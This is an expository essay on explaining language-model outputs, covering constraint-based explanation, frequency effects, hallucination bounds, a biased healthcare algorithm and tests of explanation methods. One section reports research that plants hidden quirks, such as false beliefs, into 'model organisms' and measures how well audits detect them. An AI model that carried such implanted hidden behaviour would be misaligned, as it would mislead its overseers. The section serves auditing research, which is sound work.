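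These measures don't test the explanation very well. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when the personality was withdrawn, but that only stopped the instructions from being used and didn't change the trained weights. Removing the reward and filtering the data together also makes it impossible to tell how much each contributed. The paired design would branch the run before the Nerdy training and remove only the reward from one copy. OpenAI reports no such comparison, so the case for the reward rests on several observations that are consistent with each other.

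Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, lists other gaps in the account. It gives no absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could be from one very small number to another. It also has no confidence intervals and no breakdown of how much of the effect came from the instructions, the reward, the fine-tuning data, or users who had started to imitate the model.

Another objection is that OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured these words. The reward was meant to encourage a nerdy and playful style, which could as easily have led to metaphors about robots or dragons. The model must also have mentioned creatures occasionally before the reward could reinforce this, and OpenAI says the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1. If the reward came from another trained model, as is common, that model's high scores for goblins are themselves model outputs, and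 one could look for the instructions or training examples behind them.

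## Explaining an output by constraints that hold across training runs

OpenAI explained the goblins by one reward used to train particular models. But some facts about a model's outputs would have been the same whatever happened in a particular run, so the details of that run explain very little about them. A constraint, meaning a fixed condition that every run had to meet, explains them better.

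### Grading on a curve

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, borrow an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. Garfinkel objects that the quality of her exam doesn't explain her grade, because several students could have written original and thoughtful exams, but only one could have got the A. It is more accurate to say that she got the A because she wrote the best exam in the class.

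The curve fully explains why only one student got an A, but not why Mary got it rather than Tom, which depends on their exams. If all fifty students had written much better exams, there would still have been one A, so even a complete record of how the teacher marked each exam wouldn't explain why there was only one. A constraint explains more than the particular path does when every path the constraint allows would have led to the same result.

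Suppose Nora's bank lent only to the highest-scoring 10% of applicants, instead of to everyone who scored at least 36. The quota would explain why the bank refused 90% of applicants, whatever the model's weights. Whether it refused Nora would depend on everyone else's scores as well as her own, so "an income of 40 would have been enough" would be true only if the other applicants stayed the same.

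### A proof for the two-weight model

In the two-weight model, x1 equals x2 in every training example. For an example with input (x, x) and target y, the slopes of the squared loss are

> slope for θ1 = 2·(prediction − y)·x
>
> slope for θ2 = 2·(prediction − y)·x

The two slopes are identical, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and θ1 − θ2 keeps its starting value. Call that value d. If training converges, the weights fit the data perfectly, so θ1 + θ2 = 2. Adding the two equations gives 2·θ1 = 2 + d, and therefore

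> output on (1,0) = θ1 = 1 + d/2

This formula explains the outputs from the three starting points in the previous section. Its proof doesn't use the step size, the order of the examples or the number of copies, so none of these affects the output as long as training converges. With a hundred copies of example A instead of two, the step size has to be below 0.005 rather than 0.25 for training to converge, but the output is the same. Momentum doesn't change the output either, because running averages of equal slopes are equal. Recording every step of one run could not establish that the output is independent of these choices.

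The proof does need x1 and x2 to be equal in every example. Adding one example that pairs (1,0) with 5 makes the output 5, whatever d is. It also needs the loss to be the only thing that moves the weights. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights from the previous section, breaks this condition. A penalty of λ·(θ1² + θ2²) adds 2λ·θ1 to one slope and 2λ·θ2 to the other, so at each step

> new gap = (1 − 2·step size·λ) · old gap

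With the previous section's values, λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the factor is 0.99. Starting from (2,0), where d = 2:

| Steps | Gap between the weights | Output on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The formula 1 + d/2 predicts an output of 2 throughout. The step size now matters too, since halving it makes the gap shrink about half as fast. After enough steps, a different constraint explains the output. The penalised loss has only one minimum, so every start leads to 0.98. An explanation by constraint holds only when its conditions are met, and a small change to the training procedure can break them unnoticed.

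### Which solutions training prefers

Researchers call this kind of preference among equally good solutions implicit bias, because it comes from the optimiser rather than the loss. In the two-weight model, the perfect solutions form the line θ1 + θ2 = 2. Gradient descent moves at right angles to this line, so it reaches the solution nearest to its starting point. The same is true of any linear model with squared loss that ends up fitting its data perfectly, because each update is a linear combination of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the perfect solution whose weights have the smallest norm.

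In a deep network, the slopes depend on the weights in a more complicated way, and no equally simple rule covers all cases. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, turn to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Instead of following one training run, it assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given n training examples. For the region around one solution, approximately,

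> −log(unnormalised probability of the region) = n·loss + c·log n

Here c is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is low when many nearby settings of the weights do equally well. Comparing a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one, the simple one is more probable as long as

> n / log n < (difference in c) / (difference in loss)

Suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example than the accurate solution's, and its c is 5 lower. The simple solution is then more probable up to about 4,200 examples, and the accurate one is more probable after that. A model could therefore give a crude answer even though a better rule fits its training data more closely.

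The main assumption is that gradient descent behaves like this probability distribution, with more training steps acting like more examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. To support the assumption, they cite experiments in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems given in the prompt. During training, the models first approached a general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one task in small models. The theory also doesn't help explain the two-weight model's output of 1, since all the solutions on the line have the same loss and the same c.

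Their broader aim is to explain how patterns in data produce structure inside models, and how that structure determines behaviour on new inputs. Small language models do seem to learn in order of depth, starting with pairs of neighbouring tokens and going on to longer sequences and then nested brackets. To link particular patterns to particular components, researchers in this programme measure

> susceptibility = rate at which a measure of internal structure changes as the training data shift towards a pattern

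This resembles an influence function, but it averages over many plausible weight settings instead of describing one trained model, so it is better suited to finding what different training runs have in common.

*Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to identify the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and to link it to repeated patterns in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed 780,000 sets of susceptibilities for a Pythia model with 14 million weights. These sets formed clusters for hundreds of patterns, from the starts of sentences to mathematical notation, and the structure persisted in models of other sizes. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation to choose data that should produce a desired structure, an intervention that could test the theory. This work links data to model components, so explaining a particular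 output also requires showing that the output depends on the relevant component.

### Errors that come from predicting text

Another kind of constraint is the task that a model trains on. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, worked out which errors one should expect from a system that learns to predict the next word of internet text. By Bayes' rule,

> P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) · P(output)

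The last factor is how common the output is as a piece of text. One of the tasks tested is to decode messages in which each letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Each message has only one correct decoding, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a trained network's estimates leave some probability for wrong answers, so how common each possible answer is also matters.

In one message, the correct decoding ended "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the first factor was 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", but the sentence with "changed" was 100 times as common. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the wrong answer has the higher product. If the first factor for "changed" had been exactly 0, its product could not have been higher, however common the sentence was.

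McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text. They should also do better on common tasks, because more practice makes the first factor more accurate. The commonness of the input should matter less, since networks often generalise to new inputs. They tested five models on 11 tasks, with these results for GPT-4:

| Task | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
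| Decoding the 13-place cipher | Likely or unlikely answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely or unlikely answer | 97% or 53% |
| Swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | Likely or unlikely answer | 83% or 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version | 42% or 23% |
| Decoding other shifts | The three commonest shifts or the rest | At least 50% or under 3% |

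The errors also fit the analysis. One message encoded with a rare shift was about a university professor, but GPT-4 decoded it as "To be or not to be". If a model can't identify which answers fit the input, its output depends only on how common each answer is, and famous quotations are common. How common the input was mattered little, except when the task was to give a public figure's birthday, which nobody can work out from a name.

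The preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), adds that models need not compute the two factors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the argument as a computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves but does not specify the mechanism. The prediction should therefore hold regardless of which circuit does the decoding.

It is less clear that next-word prediction in particular is responsible. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models text would probably favour likely outputs, and that any statistical learner would do better on common tasks. All five models were trained on next-word prediction, so comparing them can't separate its effects from those of modelling text or statistical learning in general.

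OpenAI's o1 offers a partial test because it had additional training in reasoning. McCoy and the same colleagues examined it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared, with o1 scoring, for example, 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters. But o1 used far more tokens for the second kind, and an accuracy gap reappeared on harder sorting problems. Task frequency can therefore affect how many tokens the model uses even when its answers are all correct. Since o1 was presumably also trained on next-word prediction, these results don't isolate the effect of that objective either.

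These models are old, and one that can run code should decode such ciphers easily, as McCoy and colleagues expected. Recent studies find related effects in other tasks. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability problems and found that accuracy fell by over 20% when familiar problems were disguised. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) puts rare words into grammar tests. Average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8% on one test of passive sentences, but rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on a test of sentences with "there". When the models instead had to answer yes or no, accuracy on the "there" test fell from 88.5% to 76.1%. Rarity therefore isn't the only influence, and *FreqBLiMP* suggests that it interacts with the constructions in which each word can occur.

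Words like "may" can express permission or possibility. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' ability to tell such senses apart correlated with how common each sense was only when the context was ambiguous. Bayes' rule predicts this, because a clear context makes the likelihood outweigh the prior.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence about frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models trained on a mixture of correct mathematics and a consistent but false system. The models preferred the false system's answers in 72% of pairs when that system made up 60% of the mixture, and in 90% of pairs when it made up 80%.

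### Facts that appear only once

Frequency can also explain how often a model invents facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once. A classic result in statistics then implies that about a fifth of new birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays never appeared in the data. If a model imitates the source well, about a fifth of its birthday statements will also be about such people, and it can only guess their birthdays.

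Their theorem gives the lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With a share of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. It approaches the often-quoted 20% only for very large datasets.

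Like the grading curve, this result explains how many errors to expect but not which ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Random sampling explains why the model gave one date rather than another, while the lack of any pattern in birthdays helps explain why it was likely to be wrong.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the model is calibrated at one particular threshold, so that the answers it rates as likely make up the right share of its output. Calibration is plausible for a base model, which has only been pretrained, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Further training can change this. Invented answers aren't inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never produce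 them.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala is uninformative in its general form once the training set is large enough, and that removing this limit requires an assumption about how probable the different facts are. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) adds that the theorem's measure of miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers often can't observe. Kalai and colleagues' δ is easier to estimate, using samples of training text and the model's output.

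Kalai and colleagues cite a different constraint for finished chatbots. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points. They prove that guessing gets the best score on tests without this penalty, but showing that these tests made a particular model guess would require training it with a different scoring rule.

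### Whether these explanations are causal

The rule that θ1 − θ2 never changes is algebraic, so it seems odd to call it a cause. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that explanations of model outputs are mathematical in general. A model is a function, and software is a specification that many different computers can carry out. Strictly speaking, neither has causes or effects. But the output depends on the input, and the function depends on the data and training procedure. Buijsman thinks this dependence is enough to support claims about what would have happened otherwise, so researchers can keep using structural equations without calling them causal.

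The equation output = 1 + d/2 can equally be written as d = 2·(output − 1), so it doesn't show why the starting gap d explains the output and not the reverse. Some philosophers reply that the dependence runs only one way because many different inputs could produce the same change in the output. Buijsman rejects this because programs that search for the nearest counterfactual can return a single input for a desired output. His own answer is that any computer carrying out the procedure must set the starting weights before it can compute the output.

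This answer is open to criticism because it takes the direction of explanation from physical computers, where the steps really do cause one another. Buijsman quotes Erasmus and colleagues, who describe an image passing through the layers of a medical network as a causal process. People also often ask about particular events. If a bank's computer refused Nora on a particular day, that event had causes, which might include a software bug. Buijsman sets bugs and hardware faults aside because they are not part of the abstract model, but someone investigating the refusal can't ignore them. The causal view therefore seems right for an output that a computer actually produced, and the mathematical view for what the function would give in principle. Both views lead to the same experiments, so the choice between them matters little for most methods.

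The mathematical view is most convincing for theorems that rule out certain outcomes. One of Buijsman's examples concerns three definitions of fairness between two groups: equal rates of positive predictions, equal rates of detection among true cases, and equal rates of false alarms among the rest. (He states the last as equal true negative rates, which comes to the same thing.) For each group,

> rate of positive predictions = b·(detection rate) + (1 − b)·(false alarm rate)

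where b is the share of true cases in the group. Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of the other have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both groups. It then flags 50% of the first group but only 26% of the second. Equal detection and false alarm rates lead to equal rates of positive predictions only if b is the same in both groups, or if the test flags sick and healthy people equally often and is therefore useless.

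A mistake in training cannot explain this trade-off, because every possible model is subject to it. An interventionist in Woodward's tradition could still call the difference in b a cause, since making the shares equal would remove the conflict.

### The healthcare algorithm that predicted cost

Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that some of the most important constraints on a model's outputs lie in society rather than in the model. Their main case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The key assumption, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, was that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. But the algorithm predicted each patient's costs and used them in place of need.

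Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. They estimate that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% (abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*). Smart and Kasirzadeh report that care for Black patients cost $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each extra condition added $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost, a Black patient would need nearly one more condition than a White patient to get the same score.

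This constraint holds across training runs because a model that predicted costs perfectly would reproduce the whole $1,800 gap. Changing the architecture, optimiser or seed could not have removed the gap without making the predictions less accurate.

Feature scores alone probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. Smart and Kasirzadeh expect these scores to highlight a patient's past costs, which would correctly describe the model. A counterfactual explanation might have been that the patient would have qualified with higher medical bills, which could also be true. But the prediction target isn't an input, so it gets no score, and neither method compares the prediction with the patient's health. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by checking the risk scores against signs of uncontrolled illness.

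In their socio-structural explanation, Smart and Kasirzadeh also attribute the difference in costs between equally sick patients to historical exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in healthcare for Black communities. They give a similar invented example of a hiring model that deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap. Among the candidates, 40% of women have gaps averaging 2.5 years, while 10% of men have gaps averaging one year. The average deduction is therefore 0.1 for women and 0.01 for men. A feature score can correctly report each candidate's deduction, but explaining the tenfold difference requires knowing why more women interrupt their careers.

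This is partly an explanation of the data, since unequal access to care explains why hospitals spent less on Black patients, which they would have done without any algorithm. But data are an input to training, so whatever shaped them is also an earlier cause of the output. The pipeline equations would need another line to include this cause, with costs depending on both illness and access to care. If access had been equal, predicting cost would have done much less harm.

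Changing the target would also have reduced the bias, even if access had remained unequal. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure. The scores tracked spending rather than need because of the choice of target, and that choice disadvantaged Black patients in particular because access was unequal.

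A hospital can use the first explanation to improve its scores, but patients would still have unequal access to care. The second explanation is also harder to establish in detail. Working out how much exclusion, access and underinvestment each contributed to the $1,800 gap would require evidence about the care that patients sought, were offered and received.

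## Checking whether an explanation is correct

Most explanations of model outputs are estimates, and an estimate can look convincing and still be wrong. Four tests, listed roughly from least to most effort, help catch wrong explanations: repeating the calculation, applying the explanation method to a model with random weights, applying it to a model whose outputs have a known cause, and using the explanation to predict the result of a new intervention.

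### Repeating the calculation

Many methods rely on random samples, so running them twice can give different answers. For example, the Shapley values of x1·x2 at (1,1) are 0.5 each, but in any one order the feature that joins second gets 1 and the other gets 0. An estimate from 10 random orders therefore has a standard error of 0.16. If feature 1 joins second in seven of them, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, which makes feature 1 look more than twice as important as feature 2. With 1,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.016.

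What should vary between repetitions depends on the question. If the question is about an output of one particular model, the weights should stay fixed and only the samples and other incidental choices should change. If it is about what a training recipe tends to produce, each repetition should train a new model. The scores may then differ because the models differ, even if the method is stable.

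Testing on new samples also exposes chance findings from a search through many candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who tests 1,000 irrelevant activations at the usual 5% threshold can expect about 50 to pass by chance. Only two or three of those should pass again on new inputs.

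Repeating a method can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. For example, averaging over more random orders brings the scores for x1·x2 closer to 0.5 whether or not 0 was a sensible replacement for a missing feature.

### Testing the method on a random model

Julius Adebayo and other researchers proposed the second test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows the scores of an image's pixels as a picture. The test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it depends little on what the model learned. Gradient scores pass the test for a linear function because they are the function's weights. A method that traced the outlines of objects would fail, since it would draw the same plausible picture for every model. A companion test trains a new model on shuffled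 labels and checks whether the map changes.

According to Sarpong and Commey, published results show that gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients pass both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, fails both. They cite no such results for KernelSHAP or LIME.

A method can pass this test and still give wrong scores. Suppose it gave x1 the weight of x2 as its score, and gave x2 the weight of x1. Its scores would change with the weights, so it would pass, but they would be wrong whenever the two weights differed.

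Failing a sanity check doesn't prove that an explanation method is wrong either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. It created images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient. It highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps looked different from a random model's.

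### The study of 30,000 image classifiers

Comparing one trained model with one random model gives little information about differences between trained models. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, therefore used 30,000 small image classifiers that other researchers had already trained on four standard datasets. The architecture and random seed were the same throughout, but those researchers had drawn the hyperparameters, such as the optimiser and the type of starting weights, at random. Karimi and colleagues could therefore treat each hyperparameter like a treatment in a medical trial. For a given image,

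> effect of a setting = average distance between the results with that setting and with the alternatives

where the average also runs over the other hyperparameters. They computed this once with the model's prediction as the result and once with its saliency map. If the map reflects the prediction, settings that change one a lot should also change the other a lot. For comparison, they included a useless "explanation" that just copies the prediction, for which the two effects have a correlation of 1.

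None of the four methods tested came close to that. For gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was moderate at best. It tended to rise with model accuracy but fell among the most accurate 1% of models.

A hyperparameter can affect the map by changing the prediction or without changing it. To separate the two routes, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the models, recomputed the maps and measured how far the correlation dropped. A large drop means that much of the effect went through the prediction. On this measure, the methods fell further short of the copy when the models were more accurate. Most of the effect bypassed the prediction for SmoothGrad and for Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image.

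This result shows that the maps reflect much besides the prediction, but not that they misdescribe the models. On the input (1,1), for example, linear models with weights (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) all predict 2, but they use the two features differently, so a correct explanation should differ between them. The evidence against the maps is also weaker because the networks were tiny, with about 5,000 weights each.

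### Random models as a statistical baseline

Since then, researchers have found plausible explanations in random networks with newer methods too, including circuit searches and the flexible maps used for causal abstraction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. One applies the same method to many random models, scores how well each explanation fits, and computes

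> p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random models)

If 3 of 100 random models do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A p below 0.05 requires at least 20 random models.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

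The other layers may still contain the information. A word like "terrible" indicates a review's sentiment, and the word is still recognisable after passing through layers with random weights. The probe's success on the other layers is therefore not evidence that training taught them anything about sentiment.

The choice of random model also matters. In an experiment on the locations of places, researchers kept a small Pythia model's trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent each word) and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers ended up clearly better than the random ones, which is evidence that the later layers add location information of their own.

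### Planting a known cause

A more demanding test uses a model for which the correct explanation is known. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text classifiers. Researchers add a telltale word to the training texts with one label, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an explanation method ranks it near the top. They need to verify this because the model may ignore the added word, and a method that ranks it low would then be correct.

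For language models, researchers train "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately added behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether it matters how they add it. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained 61 models from two small base models, using seven procedures:

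- fine-tuning on sample conversations, with or without unrelated data;
- fine-tuning on documents that express the quirk indirectly, with or without unrelated data;
- preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, with or without unrelated data;
- mixing the quirk into the preference data from the base model's original training.

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so they adjusted the training until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four methods for finding the quirks, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

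Some training procedures made a quirk much easier to find than others, but the ranking of procedures often changed with the quirk, the base model and the method. The source of the training data also mattered, but the order of the data made little difference for the one quirk tested. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make the test more realistic, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

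The largest difference came from training a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the new ones, possibly because the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace, which the new models don't acquire because they learn from more ordinary answers.

In a follow-up, *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace looked at what else the training had changed. Across 19 of these models, the logit lens, which translates activations directly into likely words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test.

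This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that more realistic training often hides a quirk better. But that finding came mainly from other methods, and the correlation rests on few models with only three quirks among them. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a test model for side damage, and reducing it by averaging the weights with those of the original model:

> final weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · trained weights

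A smaller q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour.

One success on one planted cause is weak evidence that a method will find natural causes. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models from many training procedures, but their own results come from harmless quirks in models with about a billion weights.

### Predicting a new intervention

A method can pass all these tests and still give a wrong explanation of a particular output. One can test the explanation itself by using it to predict something that was not used to produce the explanation.

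When the two-weight model started from (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), its outputs on (1,0) were 1, 1.5 and 2. Two formulas fit these results:

> output = 1 + (starting θ1 − starting θ2)/2
>
> output = 1 + (starting θ1)/2

The two formulas agree because θ2 started at 0 every time. Starting from (3, 0) wouldn't distinguish them, since both predict 2.5. From (0, 1), however, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1. Training from there leads to the weights (0.5, 1.5), so the output is 0.5 and the second formula is wrong.

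In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the results that suggested an explanation to training data, and new results to test data. An explanation's success on new results is better evidence for it than its fit to the old ones. They also prefer explanations that are hard to adjust after a failed prediction, because an explanation that can fit any result predicts nothing.

The same standard applies to explanations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that describes a model's activations in sentences, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news." This description may be plausible but false, and one could test it by altering those activations and checking whether the answer becomes blunter.

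When an explanation predicts amounts, one can score it by

> error = average over new interventions of (predicted change − actual change)²

Sarpong and Commey call a version of this infidelity. The linear datamodeling score does a similar job for training examples.

If deleting an image's highest-scoring pixels makes the classifier fail, the reason may be that the altered image is unlike its training images. One alternative is to train a new model on images without those pixels and measure how much accuracy drops. This avoids testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the new model may learn to use other pixels, so a small drop doesn't show that the original model ignored the deleted ones.

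### Correct predictions from the wrong cause

An easier check than intervening on the model is to use the explanation to predict its outputs on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which satisfy only the first rule.

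Some models had attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers could therefore use a model's attention on familiar strings alone to predict how it would handle the new ones.

They then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. If the tracking heads carried out the nesting rule, this should have made the models worse at applying it. Models with one kind of tracking head did get worse, but those with the other, more common kind got better. In the models that improved, the tracking heads had been interfering with the rule, even though they predicted its use.

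These heads resemble a barometer, which predicts rain without causing it. Someone who only wants a warning about how a model will treat unfamiliar inputs can use such a correlation if there are enough similar models to establish it. But the correlation doesn't meet Woodward's standard for an explanation, and disabling the heads to weaken the nesting rule would often have strengthened it instead.

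The effects of interventions don't reliably carry over from one kind of input to another either. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Interventions should therefore be run on the kind of input that the explanation is about.

### What to do when methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six feature attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreements have three main causes:

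- **Different questions.** Shapley values from independent and conditional draws can differ although both are correct, so one has to choose the question. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that the methods explain the same number, use the same features and have the same baseline.
- **Unstable estimates.** If repeating a method changes its scores about as much as switching to the other method does, it needs more samples.
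- **Real error.** If two methods address the same question and each gives stable but different answers, at least one is wrong. A new intervention on which their predictions differ can show which.

Sometimes several explanations pass every available test, as with the circuits in small networks. Reporting all of them is then more accurate than picking one.

Schoenegger and Roth's *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026) illustrates all three causes. They tested 12 methods of scoring training documents, which use gradients, the model's own activations, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and compared the scores that the methods gave to 1,000 documents per fine-tuned model.

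Methods that use the same kind of information mostly represented the documents similarly, but their rankings correlated only moderately. Methods that use different kinds agreed much less. In another test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text embeddings.

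Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. Methods based on shared words often matched documents because the documents used the same prompt template, while gradient methods picked out documents with a similar structure or way of answering. Unstable estimates are unlikely to be the main reason, because the pattern of agreement was similar across models and datasets, although individual scores could still be noisy.

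Real error is harder to rule out. Simple gradient similarity and influence functions are both meant to estimate how a training document affected an output, yet their rankings had almost no correlation on average. Each still predicted the other's pairwise choices well, and Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods agree about the relative importance of documents. But their test fits a separate coefficient for each output, and that coefficient can be negative, so the test can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse. If two methods ranked the documents identically for one output and in opposite orders for another, their average correlation would be 0, but the pairwise accuracy would be 100%. Retraining without some of the documents would show which method is more accurate, but this study didn't include any retraining. Even if similar methods agreed, they could be wrong in the same way.

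### A report on the two-weight model

A reader can judge an explanation only if its author states how they reached it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for feature scores, which includes the exact output, the baseline, the number of samples, and the result of at least one randomisation test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that authors should name the alternatives they have not ruled out. A short report on how examples A and B affected the two-weight model could look like this:

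| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The trained model's prediction on (1,0), which is 1. |
| Contrast | The prediction of a model trained without A and B, which is 0. |
| Intervention | Delete A, B or both, then retrain to convergence from (0,0) with a step size of 0.05 and no penalty on large weights. |
| Estimate | Deleting both lowers the output by 1. Deleting either one alone changes nothing. |
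| Uncertainty | None for this model, since nothing in its training is random. If each starting weight came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the effect of deleting both would average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between seeds. An average over 20 seeds would have a standard error of 0.016. |
| New prediction | If A and B set the output, it should be half their shared target. Changing both targets to 6 should therefore give 3, and retraining does give 3. |
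| Untested assumptions | Without A and B, the dataset would have contained only C. Whoever collected the data might have added other examples instead. |

For a large language model, the estimate would usually come from an influence function or another approximation instead of retraining. The report should then state this and how well the approximation has matched actual retraining on similar models.
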